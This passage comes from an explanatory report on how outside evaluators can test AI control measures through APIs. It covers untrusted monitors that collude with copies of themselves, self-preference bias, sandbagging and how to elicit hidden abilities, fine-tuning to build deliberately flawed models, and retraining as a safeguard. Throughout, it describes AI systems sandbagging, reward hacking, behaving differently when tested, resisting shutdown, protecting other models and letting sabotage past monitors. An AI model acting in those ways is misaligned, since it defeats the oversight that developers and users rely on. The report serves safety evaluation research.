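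For control evaluations, the other items on Apollo's list look more useful. A model with fewer safeguards makes a better simulated adversary, and the raw chain of thought helps an evaluator see whether that adversary is really trying. Activations would help most in judging whether the model is inclined to attack, which a control evaluation deliberately leaves aside.

### Conclusions that survive a weak adversary

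An API-only evaluation can support some claims firmly, even if the evaluator doubts the strength of the red team. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims by how well they hold up when a model behaves differently in tests. A claim that something can happen still stands for the conditions in which the evaluator saw it. A claim about how often it happens becomes weaker, and a claim that the rate is below some limit may turn out to be the opposite of the truth. The same reasoning applies when the adversary is weak for other reasons:

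| Claim | What a stronger adversary could change |
|---|---|
| "This attack got past this monitor" | Nothing |
| "Worst-case safety is at most 85 per cent" | Nothing, apart from sampling error |
| "The safeguards stop 85 per cent of attacks" | The true figure could be much lower |
| "No attack succeeded" | One could succeed |
| "Monitor A is better than monitor B" | The order could reverse |

A red team that can manage only crude attacks may choose the wrong monitor, and the mistake is easy to overlook because testing both monitors on the same attacks seems fair. Suppose monitor A catches 95 per cent of crude attacks and 20 per cent of subtle ones, while monitor B catches 85 per cent of crude attacks and 60 per cent of subtle ones. The red team will recommend A, which is the wrong choice against a model capable of subtle attacks.

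Estimates of usefulness have the opposite bias. If a model sandbags on honest work or refuses some of it, the evaluator will count fewer good changes than the model could have produced. A company might then wrongly conclude that the untrusted model is hardly better than the trusted one. It would lose some useful work, but it wouldn't take on extra danger.

A failure that an outsider finds is real only if the harm occurred in the sandbox and the monitor received the full transcript. The outsider can then send the attack to the developer, who can test whether it also gets past the company's own monitor.

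## Can an outsider test whether a model would cover for its own copies?

A developer may want its most capable model to be both the agent and the monitor, because a weaker monitor could miss sabotage that it doesn't understand. A trusted monitor will also fall behind if only the agent improves, which can't happen when the monitor is a copy of the agent. AISI reports that developers often use one instance of a model to oversee another, and that researchers can't yet establish which models deserve trust.

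Using a copy in this way is called untrusted monitoring. If the agent might work against its developer, as a control evaluation assumes, so might an identical copy. The copy could recognise a harmful change and deliberately give it a low score, which is collusion. The invented company's 85 per cent catch rate would then mean little, because it describes a monitor that was trying to catch harmful changes. AISI lists collusion between untrusted models among the basic questions control research still has to study.

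The risk has three parts:

- Recognition: the monitor can tell that its own model did the work.
- Leniency: the monitor judges that work less harshly than it would judge the same work from another source.
- Intent: the monitor would act on this to let harm through when the stakes are real.

An outsider with an API account can measure recognition and leniency under test conditions, but can't settle intent.

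### Does the monitor recognise its own model's work?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models could recognise their own summaries of news articles. Each model saw two summaries of the same article, one its own and the other by a person or another model, and had to pick its own. It then chose again with the order reversed, because the order often changed the answer. GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90 per cent after training on 500 examples. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, which suggests that recognising their own work might make models more lenient towards it.

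Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found almost no recognition in newer models. They collected 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words, with equal numbers from ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10.3 per cent of the time on the shorter texts and 10.9 per cent on the longer ones, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7 per cent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40 per cent of the texts. The researchers used a commercial API service throughout, so an outsider could repeat the study.

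They also asked each model whether it had written a given text. Average accuracy was 82.1 per cent on the short texts and 72.3 per cent on the long ones, below the 90 per cent a model would get by always answering "no". But a model can score below 90 per cent and still show some recognition of its own texts. Suppose it says "yes" to 6 per cent of its own texts and 1 per cent of everyone else's. Its accuracy is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 99, or 89.7 per cent, yet it is six times as likely to claim a text it wrote as one it didn't. An evaluator should therefore compare the two "yes" rates. Even these may understate recognition if a model is reluctant to answer "yes". GPT-5 almost never claimed a text, and in one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain.

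*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reported much better recognition. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could distinguish its own text from that of people and other models with very high accuracy, even from a sentence or two. The result also depends on the question asked. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier study found that models asked to identify their own answers picked whichever answer seemed best. An outsider should test the particular monitor on the kind of work it will read, since a model that recognises its own essays may not recognise its own code changes.

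A monitor that can't recognise a model's style may still be able to identify from context which model did the work. Its instructions might name the model it watches, or the harmful action might appear earlier in the same conversation.

### Does it judge that work more leniently?

The simplest test of leniency keeps the transcript the same and changes only the stated author. Anthropic did this for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview. Models scored agent transcripts, some of which contained unacceptable actions such as misleading the user. A small model that wasn't among those tested had produced all the transcripts, but the prompt attributed each one either to Claude or to another frontier model. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and for an earlier version of Mythos Preview the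 difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect on a task with no correct answer. Models didn't favour their own selections when they didn't know who had made them. Labelling a selection "self" raised its score and labelling it "other" lowered it, regardless of who had made it. But *The Quiet Bundling*, a test closer to code monitoring, found that coding agents using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not judge their own company's code more favourably.

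Where the work appears in the conversation can matter much more than a label. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for real software problems and rate whether the fixes were correct. In a new conversation, the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated its fix in the same reply and to 0.92 when it did so in its next reply. It stayed at 0.99 when a different model rated the fixes in those two formats, so the format alone did not cause the drop. The inflated ratings went mainly to broken fixes, which are the ones a monitor needs to catch.

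The researchers tested ten models across several kinds of task and found the bias in all ten, though not on every task. In one experiment, hidden instructions led the model to write insecure code, and monitors were up to five times as likely to approve that code when they judged it as their own earlier work. By contrast, stating in a new conversation who had written the code usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

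This may be partly because some models keep track of which messages are theirs. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found that 13 of 25 open-weight models marked their own messages internally.

A developer can avoid most of this bias by copying the transcript into a new conversation. An outsider can measure the bias by running both formats through an API, but can't see which format the developer uses. Public transcripts such as those in MALT won't reveal the bias, because the monitor under test probably didn't write them.

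### Comparing a model's work with another model's

Changing the label can't detect leniency that comes from the work itself, such as a preference for a familiar style. To detect that leniency, the evaluator has to compare transcripts from different models, and those transcripts also differ in other ways. For example, Debsarkar and Nahata's Sonnet 5 monitor caught less of Sonnet 5's sabotage than of older models'. The monitor may have been lenient with its own model, or Sonnet 5 may have written subtler sabotage.

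Question difficulty is a serious confound in tests of self-preference, because a model that gets a question wrong is often a poor judge of the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies with a control for this. They took questions on which the judge had given a worse answer than a reference model, and measured how often the judge chose its own answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's similarly poor answer to the same question, and measured how often the judge chose that one. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

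Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the self-preference that the original methods measured exceeded the control. Some models still showed a large effect. On a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4 per cent of the time, 23.3 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on one of the news datasets from Panickssery and colleagues. It chose its own worse summaries 49.2 per cent of the time, 17.8 points less often than it chose other models' worse summaries.

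Differences in quality cause a similar problem, because a judge may prefer its own answers when they really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with independent judgments of the same answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers of roughly equal quality, which it identified using benchmark results and model judges. The scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human labels. Quality is easier to check in a control evaluation because a program can confirm whether each change does harm, though it can't easily measure how well the author hid the harm.

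Style is harder to remove. Models tend to give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, including their own. An evaluator can strip out comments and run all the code through the same formatter. Having another model rewrite the changes would remove more of the style, but it might break the sabotage or make it more obvious, so the program would have to check each change again.

### A worked example

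Suppose an outsider wants to know whether model A could monitor copies of itself at the invented company.

1. Models A and B, from different developers, complete the same tasks under the same attack policy. A program confirms that each change does harm. Both models also do the tasks honestly.
2. The outsider removes names and comments, standardises the formatting and puts every change into a new conversation.
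3. Model A scores all the changes, and so does model C, from a third developer.

Model C shows whether A's sabotage is harder to catch in general. B would be worse for this because it might be lenient with its own work, which would exaggerate the difference. C should come from a third developer because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from one developer, or built on one base architecture, make more of the same mistakes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family.

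Suppose A catches 85 per cent of its own sabotage and 90 per cent of B's. The meaning of that gap depends on C:

| Monitor | Catches A's sabotage | Catches B's sabotage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 90% | 5 points |
| C, if A's sabotage is harder to catch | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| C, if A is lenient with its own work | 85% | 85% | None |

The number of transcripts needed in each group to detect the difference between 85 and 90 per cent is

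*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one (80 per cent power). At $1.50 to $9 per agent task, the 1,360 harmful transcripts would cost about $2,000 to $12,000, plus failed attempts and honest runs. A gap as large as the one Debsarkar and Nahata measured, 61 versus 78 per cent, would need only about 110 transcripts in each group.

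Using the same tasks for both authors can reduce the number of transcripts needed. If A's verdicts on the two versions of a task were unrelated, A would catch one and miss the other in 22 per cent of tasks. If sabotage is easy to catch in some tasks whoever writes it, A's verdicts might differ in only 12 per cent, and about 370 pairs would be enough. Showing that A's gap is larger than C's takes more data. For the case in the last row of the table, the outsider would need about 1,500 transcripts in each group if the two monitors' verdicts were unrelated, but fewer if the monitors tended to catch the same changes.

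These figures assume a fixed alarm threshold. Each monitor should use the same threshold for both authors, so that an error in it moves both catch rates in the same direction. Two separate thresholds, each set from 500 honest transcripts, could easily differ enough by chance to hide a 5-point gap.

The outsider should also compare false alarms on the two authors' honest work. If A gives all its own work lower scores, honest or harmful, a company that runs only A can lower the threshold and lose nothing. If A is lenient only with its own harmful work, lowering the threshold is much less useful, because catching the harmful changes it missed would mean reviewing more honest ones.

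### Why innocent leniency looks like collusion

Suppose the comparison shows that A really is 5 points more lenient with its own sabotage. A might be colluding, or it might be fooled by its own disguises. When a model disguises a harmful change, it will probably choose a disguise that it finds convincing, and its copy will tend to find it convincing too.

Different models also share blind spots. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or 3.5, independent judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Model C may therefore miss some of the same sabotage as A, which would make A's leniency look smaller than it is.

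Having another model write the same kind of sabotage may not show whether a monitor has a blind spot or is protecting its own copies. A monitor that protects its copies should start catching the sabotage when another model writes it, while one with a blind spot should still miss it. But the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured also shrank or disappeared when another model had done the work, even though they think it very unlikely that the models they tested were scheming. They conclude that a failure resembling collusion may not be decisive evidence of scheming, and that ruling out scheming doesn't rule out such failures.

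A missed change does the same damage whether the monitor was innocently lenient or colluding, so the cause makes no difference to the measured catch rate. The cause matters when a company uses the result to predict what will happen in deployment. If innocent leniency lowers the catch rate from 90 to 85 per cent in a test, it will probably have a similar effect on similar work later. A colluding monitor, however, could catch 90 per cent in every test and then ignore a serious attack in deployment.

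### Why the API can't settle intent

A model that planned to collude would have reason to monitor honestly during a test, since a good result might get it deployed as the monitor. It would only have to suspect it was being tested, and models often recognise tests without saying so. Collecting more transcripts doesn't solve this, because the measured miss rate applies to real use only if the monitor behaves the same way there, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

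Asking the model what it would do isn't reliable either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said about themselves with how they behaved. Frontier models didn't predict their own behaviour detectably better than smaller models did. Their predictions also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, which suggests they were describing AI assistants in general.

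A model may also think about who the other model is without saying so in its visible answers. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which one Claude Opus agent could give resources to another. Summaries of its reasoning mentioned model identity in 21 of 40 sessions, but its visible text did so in only one. These mentions don't show that identity affected the decision. Still, an outsider who read only the visible text would have missed nearly all of them, and customers of the flagship APIs get at most a summary of the reasoning.

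Staged scenarios can show that protective behaviour is possible. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model it tested took some misaligned action to protect another model. This result makes collusion more plausible, but it doesn't show how often a monitor would let real sabotage through. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting that the models may be averse to harming other agents in general, not just their own copies.

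If a monitor protected all AI models equally, comparing A's work with B's would show no gap. An outsider could test for this by adding harmful changes written by people, but those would differ from the models' changes in style and difficulty, so this comparison would have the same confounds.

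## What does a fine-tuning API add?

A fine-tuning API lets customers train a private copy of a model on their own examples, whereas every test described so far uses the model as the provider supplies it. An evaluator could use that copy to look for abilities that prompts don't bring out, or train it to be a more willing adversary or a better monitor. In late 2026 the main obstacle is limited availability, because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and the models customers can still train there date from April 2025.

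### How the service works

Supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, trains a model on examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets out most of these steps:

1. The customer writes a file of prompts, each with the answer that the model should give. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50.
2. The customer uploads the file and chooses a base model.
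3. The provider screens the data. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, an automated check starts when the customer launches a job, and the file has to pass before training can begin.
4. The provider trains the model, adjusting its weights so that answers like those in the file become more likely.
5. The provider tests the result. OpenAI checks 13 categories, such as violence and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail.
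6. The customer receives a name for the new model and calls it through the same API as the original.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader instead of finished answers. The grader is a program or another model that scores each answer. The service samples several answers to every prompt and changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### Low-rank adaptation

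Changing every weight in a large model for each customer would be expensive, and the provider would have to store a full copy of each result. Many services use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, a method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

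*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a square matrix of width 8,192, it contains 8,192², or 67.1 million, numbers. At rank 16, *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Training changes only the 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers in *A* and *B*, which is 0.4 per cent as many as *W* contains.

The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, so training can change every weight, but the changes have to be combinations of 16 patterns. *B* normally starts at zero, so the copy is identical to the original before training. The provider can keep one *W* for all its customers and load each customer's *B* and *A* when a request arrives.

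Thinking Machines, a company that sells fine-tuning, believes LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many uses, especially reinforcement learning. But an evaluator who fails to bring out an ability with LoRA can't be certain that full fine-tuning would also fail.

### What the customer can't see or change

With a closed model, a fine-tuning API usually keeps these things out of reach:

- The weights. Customers can use the trained model but can't download it.
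- The activations.
- The loss function, the formula for the error that training tries to reduce. In reinforcement fine-tuning the customer writes the grader, but the provider decides how its scores change the weights.
- Most checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during training. OpenAI keeps the last three from a supervised job and the three best-scoring ones from a reinforcement job. Customers can send them prompts but can't inspect them.

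The missing checkpoints make it harder to find out when a hidden ability appeared. If a supervised job makes ten passes through the data and the model improves suddenly on the second, the evaluator will have checkpoints only from the eighth, ninth and tenth. The evaluator can, however, pause a reinforcement job to create another checkpoint.

### Which models customers can train in late 2026

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined six developers and found that many offered fine-tuning through their APIs. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, so a university group that has never used the service can no longer get access. In July, OpenAI also excluded organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

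Those remaining customers can train GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI will shut down both models and their fine-tuned versions on 14 January, so a copy trained on the last permitted day would be usable for about a week. Reinforcement fine-tuning worked only with o4-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. Neither fine-tuning guide lists any GPT-5 or GPT-6 model.

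Microsoft runs its own fine-tuning service for some OpenAI models. A May 2026 version of Microsoft's *Fine tuning overview* lists the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families for supervised training, as well as open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and others. In February, however, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) had limited the extension of GPT-4o training to current customers.

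Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed o4-mini and GPT-5 in June, but GPT-5 was available by invitation only. GPT-5, the closest to a flagship model on these lists, dates from August 2025, and OpenAI will remove it from its own API on 11 December 2026.

Anthropic has not traditionally offered fine-tuning through its own API. In 2025, Google offered supervised fine-tuning of a flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, through its cloud service. It is less clear what Google offers for its newest models, but this precedent suggests that a company can let customers fine-tune a flagship model without releasing its weights.

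| Service | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | Custom loss | Weights to download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, existing customers only | o4-mini only, with shutdown set for October | No, but customers write the grader | No |
| Microsoft, mid-2026 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, some open-weight models | o4-mini; GPT-5 by invitation | No, but customers write the grader | Not for OpenAI's models |
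| Tinker, from Thinking Machines | Open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's reinforcement learning API suited only some control experiments, even when it was open to most customers. Greenblatt (2025), in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, thought safety researchers should consider using it, but described several restrictions. The API could train a model only on single exchanges, so the model couldn't practise editing a file, running the program and responding to an error, as agents in control evaluations do. Customers also couldn't use their own fine-tuned models as graders.

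Speed was a bigger problem than cost, which was $100 per hour of training. A job with only 20 inputs took two hours, although the training itself should have taken about 20 minutes, and customers could run only four jobs a day by default. Microsoft's service for GPT-5 is better suited to agents because it lets the model call the customer's tools as it reasons.

### Services that train open-weight models

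Thinking Machines launched Tinker in October 2025. Tinker runs on the company's hardware, but customers write the training program. They can also download the weights and study the activations on their own machines. This is far more access than OpenAI or Microsoft gives to its closed models.

Tinker has built-in loss functions for supervised and reinforcement learning, and it also accepts the customer's own. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how this works without sending the function to the company. The server runs the model and returns the log-probabilities of the relevant tokens. The customer's computer calculates the loss *L*, along with how much it would change if each log-probability changed slightly:

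*g*<sub>i</sub> = ∂*L*/∂ℓ<sub>i</sub>

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the log-probability of token *i*. The customer returns only the values *g*<sub>i</sub>. The server treats them as constants and differentiates the sum of *g*<sub>i</sub>ℓ<sub>i</sub> with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, this gives exactly the same update as *L* would. Because of the extra exchange, each update requires 1.5 times as much computation as one with a built-in loss and can take up to three times as long.

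A blue team with a small audit budget could use a custom loss to train a monitor to rank harmful changes above honest ones. Let *h* be the log-probability that the monitor answers "yes, suspicious" to a harmful change, and *b* the same for an honest change. A suitable loss is

*L* = log(1 + e<sup>*b* − *h*</sup>)

If *h* is −2.0 and *b* is −1.5, the monitor ranks the pair in the wrong order. The loss is 0.97, and training pushes *h* up and *b* down with a strength of 0.62. Once *h* is 3 higher than *b*, the strength falls to 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the monitor ranks badly. A standard supervised service would train on each change separately, which might improve the ranking less directly.

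Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* describes a similar option, so outsiders don't depend on one company for this. Inc. Russia reported in October 2025 that Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, had tried Tinker on control tasks with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B.

Thinking Machines also trains its own models, and released the weights of its first, Inkling, in July 2026. The company is focusing on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). An evaluator who needs the strongest possible adversary will probably need a model from another developer.

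A developer can offer fine-tuning access before it publishes a model's weights. In November, Thinking Machines offered its next release, Inkling 2 Small, on Tinker with the weights closed, while outside testers were still examining the model. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the company planned to publish the weights a week later if all the testing was complete. A developer that never intended to publish its weights could still offer fine-tuning access.

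### Bringing out hidden ability

Fine-tuning on examples of good work can train a sandbagging model, one that deliberately underperforms, to do the task properly. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They knew what each model could do with the password, so they could check how much of that ability different methods recovered without it.

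When researchers trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover a hidden ability in full. Fine-tuning on one task could also unlock abilities on other tasks, even some locked with a different password. This is encouraging for an evaluator who doesn't know exactly what a model is hiding. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no good demonstrations.

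*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) made the hidden abilities harder to recover. Prompting still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but changing the models' activations did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability of the most resistant model. An outsider with a good fine-tuning API might therefore learn more about what a model can do than someone who could read and edit its activations but couldn't train it. In AISI's sandbagging game, training likewise exposed Cedar after prompts and worked examples had failed.

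Researchers had trained all these models to underperform, though, and one that decided for itself when to hold back might respond differently.

Supervised training also needs examples at least as good as the work the evaluator hopes to see. People can write 50 good solutions to an ordinary programming task, but not to one beyond their own ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable in that case.

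Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it can't help a model that never succeeds at the task, as OpenAI tells its customers. Suppose a job samples eight answers to each of 300 prompts, or 2,400 in all. If a sandbagging model shows its real ability in one answer out of 1,000, there is a 91 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one such answer for the job to reward. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance is about 2 per cent. A model that sandbags this consistently could therefore look the same as one that lacks the ability.

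### Making a flawed model through an API

A fine-tuning API lets outsiders make a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can try out tests on it. Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that this was possible with a leading commercial model. They used OpenAI's API to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user.

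The training affected much more than the model's code. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over people, while the original model gave none. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the researchers changed the prompts so that users asked for insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as a way of writing code.

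*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) used the same kind of access to train a newer model, GPT-4.1, on more than a thousand low-stakes examples of exploiting a flawed scoring rule, for instance when writing a poem. It also trained several other models on these examples. The models exploited new scoring rules too, and GPT-4.1 developed unrelated problems, such as trying to avoid being shut down.

Models like these could be useful to control evaluators because they misbehave without an attack policy in the system prompt, so their behaviour may be closer to a real failure. They are better for checking whether a monitor notices bad behaviour that its designers didn't script than for use as adversaries, because a tendency to write insecure code is different from a plan to do harm without being caught.

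Neither study required the weights, but the API limited what the researchers could learn. Betley and colleagues couldn't examine GPT-4o's activations to see what had changed. They repeated the experiment on open-weight models and found weaker effects. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and its fine-tuned copies on 14 January 2027. Researchers can keep the training data and transcripts, but after that date they won't be able to query the same models through OpenAI's API.

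### When the provider rejects the training data

A red team needs to train on examples of harmful behaviour, which provider screening is designed to block. Greenblatt noted that moderation could obstruct some safety research and suggested that OpenAI might remove it on request. A written agreement to do so is probably the only dependable solution for an outside evaluator.

OpenAI's second check, on the finished model, can also stop the control experiment. Betley and colleagues found that a narrow flaw can spread to a model's other behaviour, so a file that passes the data screening might still produce a model that fails one of the 13 categories. OpenAI tells the evaluator which categories failed but blocks the model.

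These rejections can distort the result. Suppose the red team at the invented company submits 20 training files, each meant to give the model a different harmful habit, and the provider blocks eight. The monitor catches 11 of the other 12 models, or 92 per cent. If the provider had allowed all 20, the catch rate could have been from 55 per cent (11 of 20) to 95 per cent (19 of 20). The evaluator shouldn't assume that the missing eight resemble the others, since the provider probably blocked the most harmful ones.

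Providers have good reasons to be careful. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and has access to its safety classifiers could learn about dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and that this information would help an attacker if it leaked. The risk is smaller when a vetted group trains a model that never leaves the provider's servers.

### When training changes what the evaluator is measuring

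The fine-tuned copy is not the model the company deploys. If its score rises after training, it may have revealed an ability it already had or learned a new one. The evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by training on few examples and testing on tasks unlike those in the training file. Giving the same training to a second model also helps, if that model had a similar starting score and the evaluator has reason to think the score reflected its real ability.

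Suppose both models solve 40 per cent of 100 test tasks before training. Afterwards, the suspected sandbagger solves 70 per cent and the other model solves 50 per cent. The first improved by 20 points more than the second. If all the results are independent, the margin of error on that difference is

1.96 × √((0.4 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 100) ≈ 0.19

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 39 points. With 400 tasks, the margin of error would shrink to about 10 points. Even then, a clear difference might mean only that one model learns faster.

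If fine-tuning teaches a red team's adversary model a new skill, the safeguards face a stronger opponent than the original model, and the measured safety figure may be too low. A cautious company might accept that error, but the evaluator can no longer say that the deployed model's worst-case safety is at most the measured figure, because the original model may not be capable of the attack that succeeded.

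Training can also change behaviour that the evaluator meant to leave alone. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to measure what a model is inclined to do. The evaluator should also measure usefulness on the original model, since the fine-tuned copy may be better or worse at honest work.

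### What the provider learns about the test

The provider can see an evaluator's prompts through any API, but to fine-tune a model, the evaluator must also submit the desired answers or the exact rules for grading them. A developer could use that information to prepare a later model for the same test. Evaluators can partly protect themselves by writing new tasks for each study and keeping the final test tasks out of the training file. They should also decline the discount OpenAI offers customers who share their evaluation and fine-tuning data.

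The problem is smaller with a service like Tinker. Thinking Machines, Tinker's operator, receives the training text but not a custom loss function. An evaluator who trains Qwen there doesn't have to show the test to Alibaba, Qwen's developer. After downloading the trained weights, the evaluator can run the final test on a private machine where neither company can see it.

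## Which safeguards can be tested only by training the model?

Most of the safeguards discussed so far, such as adding a monitor, tightening the agent's permissions or hiring more reviewers, don't change the model's weights. Others involve training the model. For example, a company might train it on misbehaviour that the monitor has caught, so that it stops doing it, or on examples of good work, so that it can't keep an ability hidden. Some control protocols include this kind of retraining.

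If the developer sells access to the trained model, an outsider can test how it behaves now. Those tests don't show whether the training caused that behaviour, or whether the same training would fix a model that was working against its developer. Control evaluators have to answer the second question because they assume the model can't be trusted. To do that, someone has to train a misbehaving model as the developer would and measure how much misbehaviour is left.

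### Repeating the developer's cycle

A full test would go roughly like this:

1. Take a checkpoint from before the safeguard training and measure how often it misbehaves.
2. Give one copy the safeguard training.
3. Give another copy the same amount of training on unrelated, harmless data.
4. Test both copies in situations that neither met in training.
5. Put the first copy through whatever training the developer normally does next, and test it again.
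6. If the results are poor, change the method and start again.

Step 3 is easy to leave out, but *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that later harmless fine-tuning can erase a trained behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. Suppose a model sabotages 60 per cent of its tasks at the invented company. After the safeguard training it sabotages 10 per cent, but a copy trained on harmless data sabotages only 25 per cent. The safeguard then accounts for only 15 of the 50 percentage points of improvement.

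Step 5 matters because good behaviour can be erased in the same way. A flaw may also come back after it has been repaired. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests for this by training the repaired model again, either on the kind of data that caused the flaw or on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples. A developer might do the second kind of training just to make the model better at its work.

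The details of step 2 can decide the result. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) trained an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B, on harmless data mixed with 605 examples of reward hacking (exploiting a flawed scoring rule instead of doing the task). The trained model's hacking score on new tasks was 63.5 out of 100, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting 151 of the reward hacking examples, about a quarter, made no difference. Replacing those 151 with honest answers to the same prompts lowered the score by 21 points, though with a reported p-value of 0.2, this could be chance. A company that says it "uses caught misbehaviour in training" could mean either method.

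Some training may make a model's flaws worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests whether a training method suppresses or strengthens flaws deliberately planted in models, such as agreeing with users' mistakes.

### What an outsider would need

| Needed for the test | Why it matters | What an outsider can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from before and after the safeguard training | They show what the training changed | An open-weight model, or an older closed model on a fine-tuning service |
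| Training environments, the tasks on which the model practises | The training may work only in similar situations | Public or home-made tasks |
| Reward code, which scores the model's attempts | It determines what the model learns to do, or to hide | A guess based on what the developer publishes |
| Training software | Reinforcement learning is hard to set up | A simpler training method |
| Computing power | Every repetition is another training run | A smaller model |

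Outsiders often lack basic facts about the reward code. In November 2026, Redwood Research wrote that it didn't know whether Google DeepMind intentionally trains on its models' chains of thought. This matters for control because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to leave out the incriminating parts. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then be less useful, and a customer who sees only summaries of the reasoning probably couldn't tell why.

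Training environments can be just as important. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time. It suspects updated training environments caused the decrease, but it couldn't identify a single root cause. An outsider can compare successive models through an API but can't retrain one with the old environments to test that explanation.

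Software can be an obstacle even to researchers who have a model's weights. Anthropic published an open replication of the hidden-objective model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. The replication replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, because reinforcement learning can need complex infrastructure with little open-source support. The substitution was reasonable, but it produced a somewhat different model to test.

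Computing costs vary widely. Anthropic's study of automated researchers, described below, allowed about half an hour on one graphics processor (GPU) for each training run. OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss assumed an attacker who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum.

### Training that draws out hidden ability

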